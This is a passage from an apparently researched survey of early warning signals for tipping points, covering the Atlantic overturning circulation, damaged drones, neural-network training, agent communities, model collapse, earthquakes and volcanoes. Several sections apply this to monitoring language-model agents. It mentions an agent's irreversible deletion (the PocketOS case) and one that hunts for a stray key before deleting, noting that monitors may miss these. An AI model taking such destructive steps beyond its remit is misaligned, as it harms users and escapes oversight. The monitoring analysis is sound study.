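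The Ditlevsens estimated when conditions would reach the threshold by fitting the fold equation with added noise. They assumed that the circulation was in a steady state until a year they estimated as 1924, and that conditions have since moved towards the threshold at a constant speed. Extending that trend to the threshold gave 2057 by one method and 2065 by another, with a 95% interval from 2037 to 2109.

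That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen simulated 1,000 records from their fitted model and estimated the date again from each, so the interval shows how much chance could shift the answer if the model is right. It does not cover the possibility that there is no fold, that conditions will start changing faster or slower, or that surface temperatures are a poor guide to the current. They acknowledge that other mechanisms would make the uncertainty larger. In their own check on the temperature record, subtracting the global average once, as earlier researchers had done, instead of twice moves the estimate to 2123. That is outside the original interval, and the new interval runs from 2075 to 2288.

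Ben-Yami and colleagues argued in 2024 that historical data are too uncertain to support any prediction of such dates. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2025), which Ben-Yami co-authored, accepts that objection but still finds evidence of lost stability. Autocorrelation in temperatures from the eastern part of the northern North Atlantic began to climb in the 1990s, whereas in simulations with a leading climate model it began to climb only in the 2040s.

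Shin and colleagues explain the gap by measuring stability as the amount of fresh water that the circulation brings into the Atlantic. When this amount is positive, a weaker current brings in less fresh water, which makes the Atlantic saltier and denser and strengthens the current again. When it is negative, weakening reinforces itself. In the 1990s the observed value was about 0.1 million cubic metres per second, while the model's was 0.22 and fell to the observed level only around 2050. When the researchers compared the ocean and the model at equal stability instead of in the same year, the two warning signals matched. The observed signal is therefore less likely to be an accident of one temperature record. However, the match comes from one family of models, and Shin and colleagues give no date.

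In other simulations, the circulation survives or recovers. Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, found that winds over the Southern Ocean kept a weakened circulation going in all 34 climate models, even under extreme greenhouse warming or extreme inflows of fresh water. In Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, the circulation became weak enough to count as collapsed by a common definition, but recovered promptly when the simulated climate cooled. If the real ocean behaves like that, the signals may be warning of a severe decline that people could still reverse. But if models make the circulation too stable, as Shin and colleagues argue, its survival in them is less reassuring. The latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate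 Change found no abrupt collapse this century in current models, but no longer with high confidence, according to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility of future Atlantic overturning changes*.

### How early could a warning come?

Researchers can at least measure lead times in simulated oceans, which can collapse many times. In *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014) added fresh water to a simulated Atlantic and found significant signals up to 250 years before the collapse. Detecting them that early took about 550 years of monitoring, whereas the real temperature record the Ditlevsens used covers 150 years.

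Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning*, set a harder test, in which the signals had to distinguish simulated oceans that collapsed from others that survived the same inflow of fresh water. They ran a simple model that divides the ocean into a few boxes 20,000 times for each pattern of inflow, with different random noise each time. When the inflow rose quickly to a moderate level, 21% of the runs collapsed. The outcome therefore depended partly on noise that had yet to occur, which no monitor can detect in advance.

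The main comparison used 50,000 runs that collapsed and 50,000 that survived, all under one pattern of inflow. Two hundred years before the collapse, variance, autocorrelation and the strength of the current did no better than chance at distinguishing the two groups. This does not contradict the earlier study's figure of 250 years, because a signal can rise significantly before a collapse and still rise just as often in runs that survive.

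Zhang and colleagues also trained a neural network on these runs, and it outperformed the standard signals 150 and 200 years ahead. About a century before the collapse, its average estimate for the runs that collapsed rose above the range that covered 99% of the runs that did not. The network also worked on inflow patterns absent from its training data, though less well when the inflow rose quickly. Training it on many patterns improved its performance in those cases.

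All of this work took place within a single simple model, so the network never had to recognise a collapse in an ocean that worked differently. Before feeding in each record, Zhang and colleagues also subtracted the average of the runs that did not collapse, which left only the departures from a normal future. Nobody monitoring the real Atlantic could do this, because there are no other Atlantics to average. EWSNet's results on real lakes, after training on simulations, are a reason not to assume that such skill will carry over.

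### Forecasting without a past case

Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, describes predicting human-caused climate tipping as a "zero-shot" problem, which in machine learning means a task with no earlier examples. Earthquakes and market crashes are also hard to predict, but forecasters can check their methods against past ones. Nobody can do that for a collapse of the Atlantic circulation in a rapidly warming climate, so Lohmann argues that forecasters should have a very strong theory before they try to predict one. An unprecedented failure of an AI agent would pose the same problem.

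Slowing may appear in only a few of the many quantities that describe an ocean, and not necessarily the obvious ones. In several models, the strength of the Atlantic circulation shows no warning signal before the circulation collapses. Researchers who search simulations for places where variability increases have found about as many where it decreases. Even genuine slowing does not show how the circulation will change, because it may have several weaker states and could lose only one of its branches.

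The signal may also come late. Lohmann simulated the fold equation with μ rising from −1 to 1 over 15 time units, crossing the threshold halfway through. Variance and autocorrelation across 10,000 runs rose steeply only well after the crossing, shortly before the final drop. They rose much less when estimated with a sliding window from a single record, the only kind of data available in real monitoring. A late signal could still be useful if people can reverse the conditions, which for the Atlantic would mean lowering global temperatures in time.

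Lohmann calls the resulting dilemma a catch-22. Slowing-down signals are attractive because they seem to work without a detailed model of the system. But researchers need such a model to confirm that a rise in variance comes from slowing and to learn whether it precedes a collapse or a minor rearrangement. Once they have one, they could look for whatever signal works best in it, even if that signal is unrelated to slowing.

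In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) made the Atlantic circulation collapse in a complex climate model. They found that the results of the standard statistics depended on which stretch of the record they analysed. They proposed instead to look for a minimum in the fresh water that the circulation carries across the Atlantic's southern edge, a quantity tied to the feedback thought to drive the collapse. Lohmann similarly recommends a signal on which theory, physical mechanism, realistic models and observations all agree. Such a signal has a firmer basis than rising variance alone, but researchers can use it only for a collapse whose mechanism they already understand.

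## Do slowing-down signals appear in machines and AI agents?

Unlike a lake or an ocean, a machine can be rerun, so an engineer can damage it in small steps and test it many times at each step. The most direct test of slowing-down signals in a machine so far uses small drones.

### Drones with damaged propellers

In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) damaged one propeller at a time on a four-propeller drone. A damaged blade shakes the drone, which distorts the readings from the sensor that the steering software relies on. The software then overcorrects, which can make the motion worse. With enough damage, the corrections keep growing and the drone shoots upwards out of control. This happened consistently near 30% damage, and occasionally at 15% in demanding conditions. At 10%, the drone flew almost as well as an undamaged one.

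The researchers recorded 247 flights of about a minute each, with damage of 0%, 10% or 15%. The drone hovered, circled or flew between the corners of a box, sometimes in the wind of a large fan. The researchers measured each rotor's speed 500 times per second, subtracted a moving average, and computed the lag-1 autocorrelation in a sliding window of 0.6 seconds. They compared the median autocorrelation for each rotor in each flight.

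The AUROC for telling damaged drones from undamaged ones was 0.59 at 10% damage (95% interval 0.54 to 0.63) and 0.76 at 15% damage (0.72 to 0.80). The AUROC is the chance that a median from a damaged flight exceeds one from an undamaged flight. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the four rotors of one flight as independent. Damage to a rear rotor gave a stronger signal, with an AUROC of 0.83 at 15% damage, probably because the battery sits at the back and makes the rear rotors work harder.

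Van Beers and colleagues concede that the signal doesn't show how far away the threshold is or what is wrong with the drone. Autocorrelation also rose with damage in a second drone, whose software relies less on the misled sensor, but that drone could still hover at 55% damage. The method also needs a record of healthy behaviour for comparison. If the "healthy" drone is already close to instability, it may lose control before the signal changes noticeably.

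The study shows a difference between groups of flights, but it doesn't give an alarm threshold, hit rate or lead time. The researchers set the amount of damage before take-off, and all 247 flights ended without a crash, so the data can't show whether autocorrelation rises in the seconds before a drone loses control. A live alarm would also need more than one window of 300 readings, because chance alone shifts an estimate near 0.5 by about 0.05 in a window that size, and the typical increase at 15% damage was 0.027. A monitor would need roughly eight seconds of readings from one rotor for the increase to be twice the size of the chance error.

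It is also uncertain how much of the signal reflects slower recovery, because the researchers did not push the drones and time their recovery. Most of the increase came from the damaged rotor, so the signal may partly reflect the vibration of a bad blade. A simulation in the same study has no blades to vibrate, and its results support the slower-recovery explanation. In it, a controller steadies a weight on a spring but acts with a delay, and the system becomes unstable when the controller's strength exceeds 4.59. Autocorrelation rose as the researchers increased the strength from 0.5 to 3.

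### What the method would need from a language-model agent

A hovering drone's rotor speeds keep returning to roughly the same level, but the number of steps a language-model agent takes to recover from each error may have no steady level, because agents move from reading files to editing and testing them. Such shifts cause false alarms. Whether a warning appears also depends on which quantity is measured. In the simulated epidemic in *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011), the share of infected people gave no useful warning, but the links between people did.

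The agent's ability to recover would also have to weaken gradually. This could happen over several hundred steps if old errors and half-finished changes pile up and make each new mistake harder to repair. However, *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) reports that extensive training on long tasks makes small language models prone to repetitive loops, and an agent caught in a loop may produce unusually steady readings. Its variance would then fall instead of rising, as in the effect that Titus and Gelbaum (2019) describe in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*.

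Detecting a change in autocorrelation from 0.5 to 0.7 with reasonable confidence also requires many readings, about 125 before the change and another 125 after it. The drone produces that many in half a second, but an agent that gives one reading per command would need to run about 250 commands before the harm occurred.

A single irreversible command, like the PocketOS deletion, meets none of these conditions, and a stable agent can issue one. An agent that returns to its plan after every disturbance is stable in the sense used here, and it will carry out a destructive plan as reliably as a harmless one. Slowing could at most indicate that an agent is becoming less able to stay on task, not what its next command will do.

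A model with better pattern recognition still needs a time series that changes before the transition. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) presents one such model, trained on simulations of several kinds of tipping, including some without pronounced slowing. It gave earlier and more accurate warnings than the classical signals in systems from climate science, engineering and biology.

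Unlike lakes, agents can be copied. Researchers could save an agent partway through a long task, start dozens of copies in isolated environments, give each a small harmless failure, and count the steps to recovery. Repeating the test later in the task would show directly whether recovery had slowed, much as Dai and colleagues compared replicate yeast populations. The test would be expensive and would still detect only gradual degradation.

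### Neural networks in training

Training a neural network produces thousands of regular measurements, so it suits the method better than most agent tasks do. Engineers watch the loss, a measure of the network's error, because it sometimes jumps.

Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026), in *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on a simple arithmetic task. They tested many statistics as warnings of loss spikes, setting the alarm thresholds on one group of runs and testing them on another. One was the lag-1 autocorrelation of the weight norm (the overall size of the network's adjustable numbers). Its alarm went off within the 500 training updates before each of the 23 spikes, and its AUROC was 0.951. It also raised 2.34 false alarms per 10,000 updates, or roughly one for every real spike.

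This is a proper test of an alarm, and the results would be excellent for an alarm monitoring a lake, but they are weaker evidence of slowing down. The rules could raise an alarm when a statistic fell as well as when it rose, and a rule based only on the lowest recent loss performed equally well. In a separate experiment, the same autocorrelation statistic detected none of 28 sudden interventions in the training of an image classifier, such as freezing some of its layers. This is unsurprising because the network wasn't gradually approaching a threshold. A loss spike also isn't a catastrophe, because engineers can return to a saved copy of the network.

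*Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) measured stability more directly by calculating the largest factor by which a small deviation shrinks or grows at each training step. This factor should climb towards 1 before a loss of stability of the kind described earlier. Instead, it stayed between 1.00 and 1.04 throughout the run and did not differ systematically between a stretch with nine loss spikes and the calm training that followed. A second measure, which tracks how strongly disturbances can grow temporarily, was 5 to 50 times higher during the spikes. This shows that the second measure can detect unstable training, but not that it can predict when training will become unstable.

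In reinforcement learning, where a language model learns from rewards for its answers, the best early signal was a mismatch between the software that trains the model and the software that generates its answers. The two can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. In *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026), researchers deliberately distorted the training, and this mismatch grew noticeably while two standard measures still looked normal. It gave an early warning, but it doesn't measure recovery.

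*Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks* (2024) uses "critical slowing down" differently, for the increase in learning time as networks are made smaller, towards the minimum size that can learn the data. This slowing is a difference between networks, so it is not a warning sign for any one of them.

### Communities of language-model agents

The closest thing to measured slowing in language-model agents comes from a simulated town in *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Agents chose workplaces, shared or stole resources, and dropped out of the population when they ran short. The researchers used instructions to strengthen or remove particular values in the agents, then estimated the population at which the town was stable and the critical size below which it tended to die out.

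| Value removed from half the agents | Gap between stable and critical size | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 |
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 |

As the theory predicts, autocorrelation is higher where the gap is smaller. But both columns come from the same simulations, so they aren't independent evidence. The towns also started with anywhere from 3 to 33 agents, and the researchers subtracted an average but didn't remove any trend, so some of the correlation may come from towns growing or shrinking towards their stable size. Simple recovery also doesn't fit the town without tradition. With 0.958 of each deviation remaining after a day, the autocorrelation should still be about 0.68 after nine days, but it turned negative after eight to ten days.

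As with the drones, the researchers compared conditions they had fixed in advance. They computed autocorrelation only for towns that did not collapse, so the result includes no warning of an actual collapse. Zhang and colleagues call their use of tipping-point concepts an empirical diagnostic, not a mathematical proof.

Slowing is simpler to look for in groups of agents that tend to copy the majority. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) discusses a formula by De Marzo, Castellano and García for the chance that an agent adopts the majority opinion, where β is the strength of the majority's pull. Groups can reach a lasting consensus only if β is above 1. Below 1, if all agents update together, a small majority shrinks to about β times its size in each round, so it halves in one round at β = 0.5 but takes more than 13 rounds at β = 0.95. These are predictions from the formula that someone would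 still have to measure.

### Does an abrupt collapse rule out a warning?

Truong and Truong (2025) argue in *Entropy Collapse* that looking for slowing is pointless in a large class of AI systems. They model a system that assigns probabilities to many options. In each round, it raises every probability to the power α, rescales them to add up to 1, and mixes in a fraction β of pure chance (unrelated to the β above). An α above 1 favors options that are already likely. One example is a language model trained repeatedly on its own output, which can lose the diversity of its original data.

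Equal probabilities are stable while α is below a threshold, α_c = 1/(1 − β). Above it, one option takes over. Truong and Truong calculate that diversity is lost in a sudden jump. They conclude that no slowing can precede the jump, because they believe slowing occurs only before continuous transitions. They class the fold bifurcation as continuous, but a fold ends in an abrupt collapse, and slowing does precede it, as in the yeast experiment.

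Their own proof implies slowing as well. It shows that a small deviation from equal probabilities is multiplied by (1 − β)α in each round, which is the same as α/α_c and reaches 1 at the threshold. *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026) derives the standard result for systems that change in steps. If λ is the multiplier and σ² the variance of the noise added in each round, the lag-1 autocorrelation is λ and the variance is σ²/(1 − λ²). Applied to the model of Truong and Truong, this gives:

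| α as a share of the threshold | Rounds to halve a small deviation | Variance, as a multiple of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.97 | 23 | 17 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

Entropy, the measure of diversity that they say gives no advance warning, would also show the slowing. When the probabilities are nearly equal, entropy depends on the squares of their deviations from equality, so its autocorrelation is about λ², which approaches 1 as λ does.

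Their conclusion would be right if noise threw the system into the collapsed state well before the threshold. In their experiments with a small neural network, both states were possible from 97% of the threshold upwards, so an early jump could happen there. But by then, a small deviation would already take 23 rounds to halve.

Language models trained on their own output may still give no usable warning, but for a different reason. Truong and Truong estimate that α was already 1.06 to 1.36 times the threshold at the start of experiments published by Shumailov and colleagues in 2023, and diversity collapsed after five to nine rounds. A system that starts beyond the threshold never approaches it slowly, and nine readings are far too few to estimate a trend in autocorrelation.

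## What did the search for earthquake precursors find?

Seismologists in the 1970s expected to be routinely predicting the time, place and magnitude of earthquakes within a decade, according to Science Friday's *The Rise And Fall Of Earthquake Prediction*. Most experts now think such predictions aren't feasible, and three earthquakes strongly influenced that view.

### Haicheng, Tangshan and Parkfield

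On 4 February 1975, an earthquake of about magnitude 7 struck Haicheng in northeast China. In the months before, people had reported changes in ground level and groundwater, and strange animal behavior. Officials had issued a warning on 20 December, according to India Environment Portal's *Never again*, but the quake two days later had a magnitude of only 4.8. Then small quakes became more frequent, and officials ordered an evacuation shortly before the large one. Haicheng had about a million people, and *Historic Earthquakes*, a US Geological Survey page, puts the deaths at just over 2,000.

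Haicheng became famous as the first successful earthquake prediction. But in 2006, an international team with access to records and key witnesses found that individual scientists had made predictions and that there was no official short-term one, according to *This Day in History* in the magazine *That's*. The team found that the evacuation was triggered only by foreshocks, which are smaller quakes that precede a larger one nearby.

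China was then running the largest earthquake-monitoring programme in the world. On 28 July 1976, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake destroyed the city of Tangshan and killed about 240,000 people. No comparable foreshocks preceded it, and officials issued no warning.

Seismologists tried to record an earthquake at Parkfield, on the San Andreas fault in California, by installing instruments before it struck. Moderate earthquakes had occurred there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average every 22 years. In 1985, researchers forecast another of about magnitude 6 for around 1988, and almost certainly before 1993. It did not come until 28 September 2004. Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005), in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, found no obvious precursors. The location and magnitude matched the forecast, but *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake,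 the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* argues that an earthquake fitting such a vague description was reasonably likely by chance.

Parkfield is only one earthquake, and not a very large one. But the researchers chose the fault and the instruments before they knew the outcome, so the selection problem that Boettiger and Hastings described does not arise.

### Why a foreshock is a weak alarm

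*Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?* (Owen, 2023) explains that no known feature distinguishes foreshocks from ordinary quakes beforehand. A small quake becomes a foreshock only when a larger one follows. Even if foreshocks saved lives at Haicheng, and officials could in principle evacuate whenever small quakes begin, they would not know whether a larger one was coming. On 9 March 2011, a quake of about magnitude 7.3 struck off northeastern Japan. It looked like a main shock with its own aftershocks until the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake struck 51 hours later.

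Seismologists can still estimate the odds, because earthquakes cluster. The standard model is ETAS, short for epidemic-type aftershock sequence, in which every quake can trigger others. *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (2026) gives its formula, which in words is

expected rate at time t = background rate + Σ k(m)·g(t − s)

The sum runs over all earlier quakes, each with a magnitude m and a time s. The factor k is larger for stronger quakes, and g roughly halves whenever the time since the quake doubles. The model has no separate category for foreshocks, which are just quakes that happened to trigger a larger one.

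If a stretch of fault produces a magnitude 7 quake every 200 years on average, the chance of one in any three days is about 0.004%. In California, about one in twenty quakes is followed by a larger one within three days, and quakes become about ten times rarer with each whole step in magnitude. After a magnitude 5 quake on this fault, the chance that a magnitude 7 quake follows within three days is therefore roughly 5% × 1/100, or 0.05%, which is 12 times the usual chance. After a magnitude 6 quake it would be 0.5%, or about 120 times the usual chance, but because the base rate is so low, an evacuation would still be unnecessary 199 times out of 200.

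### Reassurance at L'Aquila

Officials can also make the opposite mistake of treating a low probability as safety. In early 2009, a long series of small quakes was shaking L'Aquila in central Italy, and a local technician was alarming residents with predictions based on radon gas. On 31 March, a government panel of experts met in the city. The deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department told a television reporter that the situation was favourable, because the small quakes kept releasing energy. On 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people. Relatives of some victims later testified that the reassurance had persuaded their families to stay indoors that night.

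The physics behind the reassurance was wrong. A magnitude 6.3 quake releases as much energy as about 2,800 quakes of magnitude 4, so a series of small ones can't use up the energy of a large one. In clustering models, each small quake raises the chance of a large one. It would have been accurate to say that the danger was higher than usual but still low, which is much harder to act on than an evacuation order or an all-clear.

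In 2012, a court convicted the official and six scientists of manslaughter. Two years later, an appeal court acquitted the scientists but upheld the official's conviction and shortened the sentence. The head of the Civil Protection Department had already appointed the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting for Civil Protection to report on what short-term forecasting could do and to suggest how authorities should use possible precursors of large quakes (*Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, 2009).

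### The rule that a precursor has to beat

A method that keeps a region under permanent alarm never misses an earthquake, so seismologists plot the share of earthquakes missed against the share of time, or of time and area together, covered by alarms. This plot is called a Molchan diagram, and *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions* (Zechar and Jordan, 2008) bases its tests on it.

Suppose ten earthquakes strike a region in 1,000 days. A prediction method declares an alarm on 100 of those days, and three of the earthquakes occur on alarm days.

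| Strategy | Time under alarm | Quakes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alarm | 0% | 100% |
| Raise alarms on 100 random days | 10% | 90% on average |
| Use the method | 10% | 70% |
| Always raise an alarm | 100% | 0% |

Random alarms fall on the straight line between "never" and "always", and a useful method lies below it. This one catches 30% of the quakes in 10% of the time, a probability gain of 3, so the chance of a quake on an alarm day is 3% instead of the average 1%. But random alarms covering a tenth of the time would catch three or more of the ten quakes about 7% of the time, so the result could easily be luck. (When quakes are rare, nearly all alarm time is harmless, so the horizontal axis is almost the same as the false-alarm rate.)

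Comparing predictions with random alarms is also too weak a test. Earthquakes cluster, so anyone can do better than random by raising an alarm after every quake. The dispute over VAN, a Greek method, shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Its three inventors, whose initials form the name, claimed to predict earthquakes from electrical signals in the ground.

Kagan (1996), in *VAN earthquake predictions*, tested 28 VAN predictions from 1987 to 1989. Seven of the 36 earthquakes that struck near any of the predicted locations met the criteria for a hit. To estimate how many hits chance would produce, Kagan shuffled the times of the earthquakes in a million trials, keeping their places and magnitudes fixed. The trials averaged 3.26 hits, and only 3.6% of them produced seven or more, which is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

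However, the inventors had adjusted their rules, which had at least six adjustable parts, after seeing the data. With a different earthquake catalogue, VAN had six hits, and the probability of doing as well by chance was about 10%. Kagan then tried the simple rule, with an alarm near each of the 46 quakes of magnitude 5 or more. It also scored seven hits, with 2.20 expected by chance. The simple rule's probability gain was 3.2, compared with 2.1 for VAN, and it needed no electrical measurements.

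Kagan had also tuned the simple rule to the data, so its exact gain means little, although the rule had only two adjustable parts. The comparison shows that clustering alone could produce VAN's record. It does not rule out a real electrical signal, and other researchers had found a significant connection, but Kagan concluded that any such connection must be weak. A monitor for AI agents should be compared with a similarly simple rule, such as raising an alarm after every failed command. That rule takes almost no work to build, and if a more elaborate monitor can't beat it, there is no evidence from the comparison that the monitor detects anything more.

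### A GPS signal two hours before

The most prominent recent claim concerns slow slip, in which part of a fault starts sliding too gradually to shake the ground. Bletery and Nocquet (2024), in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, defend a signal of this kind that they had published in 2023. They had collected GPS positions, recorded every five minutes, for the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. For each of 3,026 station records, they calculated how the ground would move if the fault began to slip where the quake later started. They then added up

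S(t) = Σ u(t)·g / σ²

where u is the measured movement, g the expected movement and σ the noise at that station. The product u·g is positive when the ground moves in the expected direction. Independent noise should mostly cancel in the sum, while slow slip before many quakes should add up.

The sum rose over roughly the last two hours. Its average over the final 110 minutes was 1.82 times the highest 110-minute average in the 46 hours before. The ratio was that high in 0.3% of 100,000 comparisons using records from random times, and the sum also climbed as steadily at the end in only 0.03% of them.

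Two geologists, Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard, reanalysed the researchers' public data and found that the signal disappeared when they removed the movement shared by GPS stations in the same region. Such stations share some errors, for example from the satellites' calculated orbits, and an error that shifts a whole network doesn't cancel when its stations' readings are added together. The 90 quakes also don't count equally, and one in Baja California carries about a fifth of the weight.

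Bletery and Nocquet confirmed this, but replied that the correction might also remove real slip. They added artificial slip to real GPS noise, and the correction erased it. But with noise from other periods, the correction generally made the artificial slip easier to see, so the test shows only that the correction could have removed real slip.

In another test, they shuffled the expected movements among the stations that had recorded the same quake. This should barely affect a signal that comes from shared noise, but it should weaken one that comes from real slip. The typical ratio after shuffling was still 1.23, which suggested to them that much of the signal may be noise. The ratio was at least as high as with the correct arrangement in 6.5% of the shuffles, which is far weaker evidence than the original 0.03%. When they added more recent quakes, for a total of 109, the ratio rose to 2.1,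 and they regard the question as open.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing precursory signals with kinematic GNSS*, found that processing GPS data one day at a time can also produce a false signal, because it can make positions jump at midnight. They applied the same method to the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck Türkiye in February 2023, at 01:17 universal time. When they processed each day separately, the ratio was 3.67, higher than at any of 192 other times, and the signal was strongest at the point where the quake began. When they processed the days together, the signal disappeared.

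Only some of the 90 quakes could have struck so soon after midnight, so this error is unlikely to explain the whole average. But it shows that a false signal can point to the right time and place, and Bletery and Nocquet rely on that kind of evidence. Even a real signal of this size could not be used to warn of a quake, because it appears only in an average over many quakes whose time, location and direction of slip are already known.

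### Forecasts made before the quakes

In a prospective test, researchers fix their forecasts before the earthquakes happen, so they cannot adjust the rules afterwards. In the largest such test in California, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability ran 27 models automatically from 2007 to 2018. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* compares more than 50,000 next-day forecasts from these models with 597 quakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. About a quarter of the models were consistent with the number of quakes, two-thirds with their locations and 95% with their magnitudes. The magnitude result is the least impressive, because the mix of small and large quakes changes little from year to year.

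Newer forecasting models did better than older ones, but models that do well on past earthquakes may not do as well on later ones. Hybrid models that had looked better than a standard benchmark on earlier Californian earthquakes were not significantly better on 40 earthquakes between 2011 and 2020.

Machine learning has not yet clearly improved earthquake forecasting. *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, 2024) tested five neural networks designed to forecast sequences of events, and none outperformed ETAS. *EPBench* (2025) turned forecasts into alarms and compared the results. ETAS predicted so many quakes that about 90% of its alarms were false, while the neural networks raised fewer false alarms but caught few quakes.

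Comparisons like these are easy to get wrong. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) reports that the researchers first fitted ETAS to a different version of the earthquake catalogue from the one they used in the comparison. ETAS with one extra parameter, for how widely the counts vary, was the model that passed their test on unusually high counts.

### Could the precursors be hidden?

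The best argument for hidden precursors comes from laboratory experiments, in which slow slip regularly accelerates before a small fault ruptures. Computer models show the same acceleration. It lasts about a microsecond in the experiments, but Bletery and Nocquet point out that it could last much longer on an uneven natural fault. Few faults have sensitive instruments close to where the slip would start, and many of the largest lie under the sea. The fact that no precursor has been seen in most places is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

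*Remotely sensing stress evolution in elastic media* (2025) describes unusual patterns in existing records of seismic noise from the days before five large earthquakes. The patterns resemble those seen in laboratory experiments. The researchers knew when each quake had struck, and they present the patterns as possible precursors, not as a method of prediction.

Parkfield is the obvious counterexample, since instruments were already in place there and recorded no clear warning. Japan's dense network of tilt sensors also showed no slow slip before the Tohoku earthquake. Any slip they missed must have been smaller than the equivalent of a magnitude 6.4 earthquake, which is about 1/8,000 the size of the main rupture. Slow slip also occurs routinely without a large earthquake afterwards, so even if forecasters detected every instance, they would still have to work out which ones precede a large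 earthquake, as they do with foreshocks.

Better instruments may not help if large quakes begin exactly as small ones do and grow only because the rupture doesn't stop. The final size would then depend on what happens during the rupture, and no earlier measurement could distinguish a large quake from a small one. An agent's search for a stray key could be similar, if searches that end in a deletion look the same as harmless ones until the agent uses the key.

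## How often are eruptions forecast, missed or falsely announced?

Volcanologists usually have more warning signs than seismologists, because magma has to move before it can erupt. As magma rises, it breaks rock, which causes small earthquakes. It also makes the ground above it swell, and it releases gas as the pressure on it drops. These signs can last for days or months at a known volcano, whereas a large earthquake can start almost anywhere along a fault.

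These signs are weaker at volcanoes where earlier eruptions have left an open channel, because new magma has little rock to break. They can also be weak before a phreatic eruption, in which groundwater heated to steam bursts through the rock above it, because fresh magma may not rise. Magma can also stop before it reaches the surface. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2025), in *Ergodic seismic precursors and transfer learning for short term eruption forecasting*, cite satellite measurements in which nearly half of the volcanoes with moving ground did not erupt.

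### Extrapolating to the moment of failure

Rock under a steady load often cracks faster and faster before it breaks. The failure forecast method, which Barry Voight proposed in 1988, uses this acceleration to estimate when the break will come. Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011), in *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*, give the underlying law. If R is the rate of a precursor, such as the number of small earthquakes per day, then

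dR/dt = K·R^α

where K and α are constants. In practice α is often close to 2. Dividing both sides by R² then gives d(1/R)/dt = −K, so the inverse rate, 1/R, falls in a straight line. It reaches zero at the moment when R would become infinite. No real rate does that, but forecasters take the date as an estimate of when the eruption will start.

| Day | Earthquakes per day | Inverse rate |
|---|---|---|
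| 0 | 10 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 15 | 40 | 0.025 |

Here the inverse rate falls by 0.005 a day, so the line reaches zero on day 20. The readings from days 0 and 10 alone give the same date, but chance can easily shift a count of 20 by four or five. A count of 25 on day 10 would move the forecast to day 17, and a count of 16 to day 27.

Forecasters fit the line to many readings, which reduces this error but doesn't remove it. Bell and colleagues simulated 200 accelerating records that all ended in failure on day 1,000. Over the last third of the record, the method predicted failure too early in every simulation. The usual way of fitting a line assumes that readings scatter evenly around it, but inverting the rates makes the scatter uneven. Fitting a curve to the original rates worked much better. For the earthquakes before an eruption of Etna in 1989, both methods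 gave dates that were too early, and fitting a line routinely gave dates that had already passed.

Most of the method's successes were found in hindsight. Voight and Cornelius (1991), in *Prospects for eruption prediction in near real-time*, showed how it might have predicted two episodes of lava-dome growth at Mount St Helens and two explosive eruptions at Redoubt in Alaska. Choosing records that ended in eruptions creates the selection problem that Boettiger and Hastings described for collapses. The method estimates when the rock will fail if the acceleration continues, but it doesn't predict whether magma will stall and end the acceleration. It has forecast at least one eruption before it happened, at Colima in Mexico in 1998.

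### Alert levels around the world

Many observatories publish an alert level for each volcano, usually a colour or a number, and raise it when the volcano shows signs of unrest. The table shows what happened to the alert level around 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013.

| Alert level | Eruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Raised in steps to a suitably high level before the eruption | 10 | 5% |
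| Raised before the eruption, but not to a high level | 28 | 14% |
| Raised, then lowered again before the eruption | 5 | 3% |
| Raised only after the eruption had begun | 76 | 39% |
| Never raised | 75 | 39% |

If the first two rows count as hits, observatories anticipated about one eruption in five. They also raised about 59 alerts, 33% of the total, for unrest that no eruption followed within 30 days. Therefore, of the alerts issued before any eruption had begun, fewer than two in five were followed by an eruption while still in force.

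Those 59 alerts were false alarms if an alert level is meant to forecast an eruption, but correct if it describes the volcano's present state. Counting them as correct raises the share of appropriate alerts to 55%. Nobody knows how many episodes of unrest passed without an alert, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated from these records.

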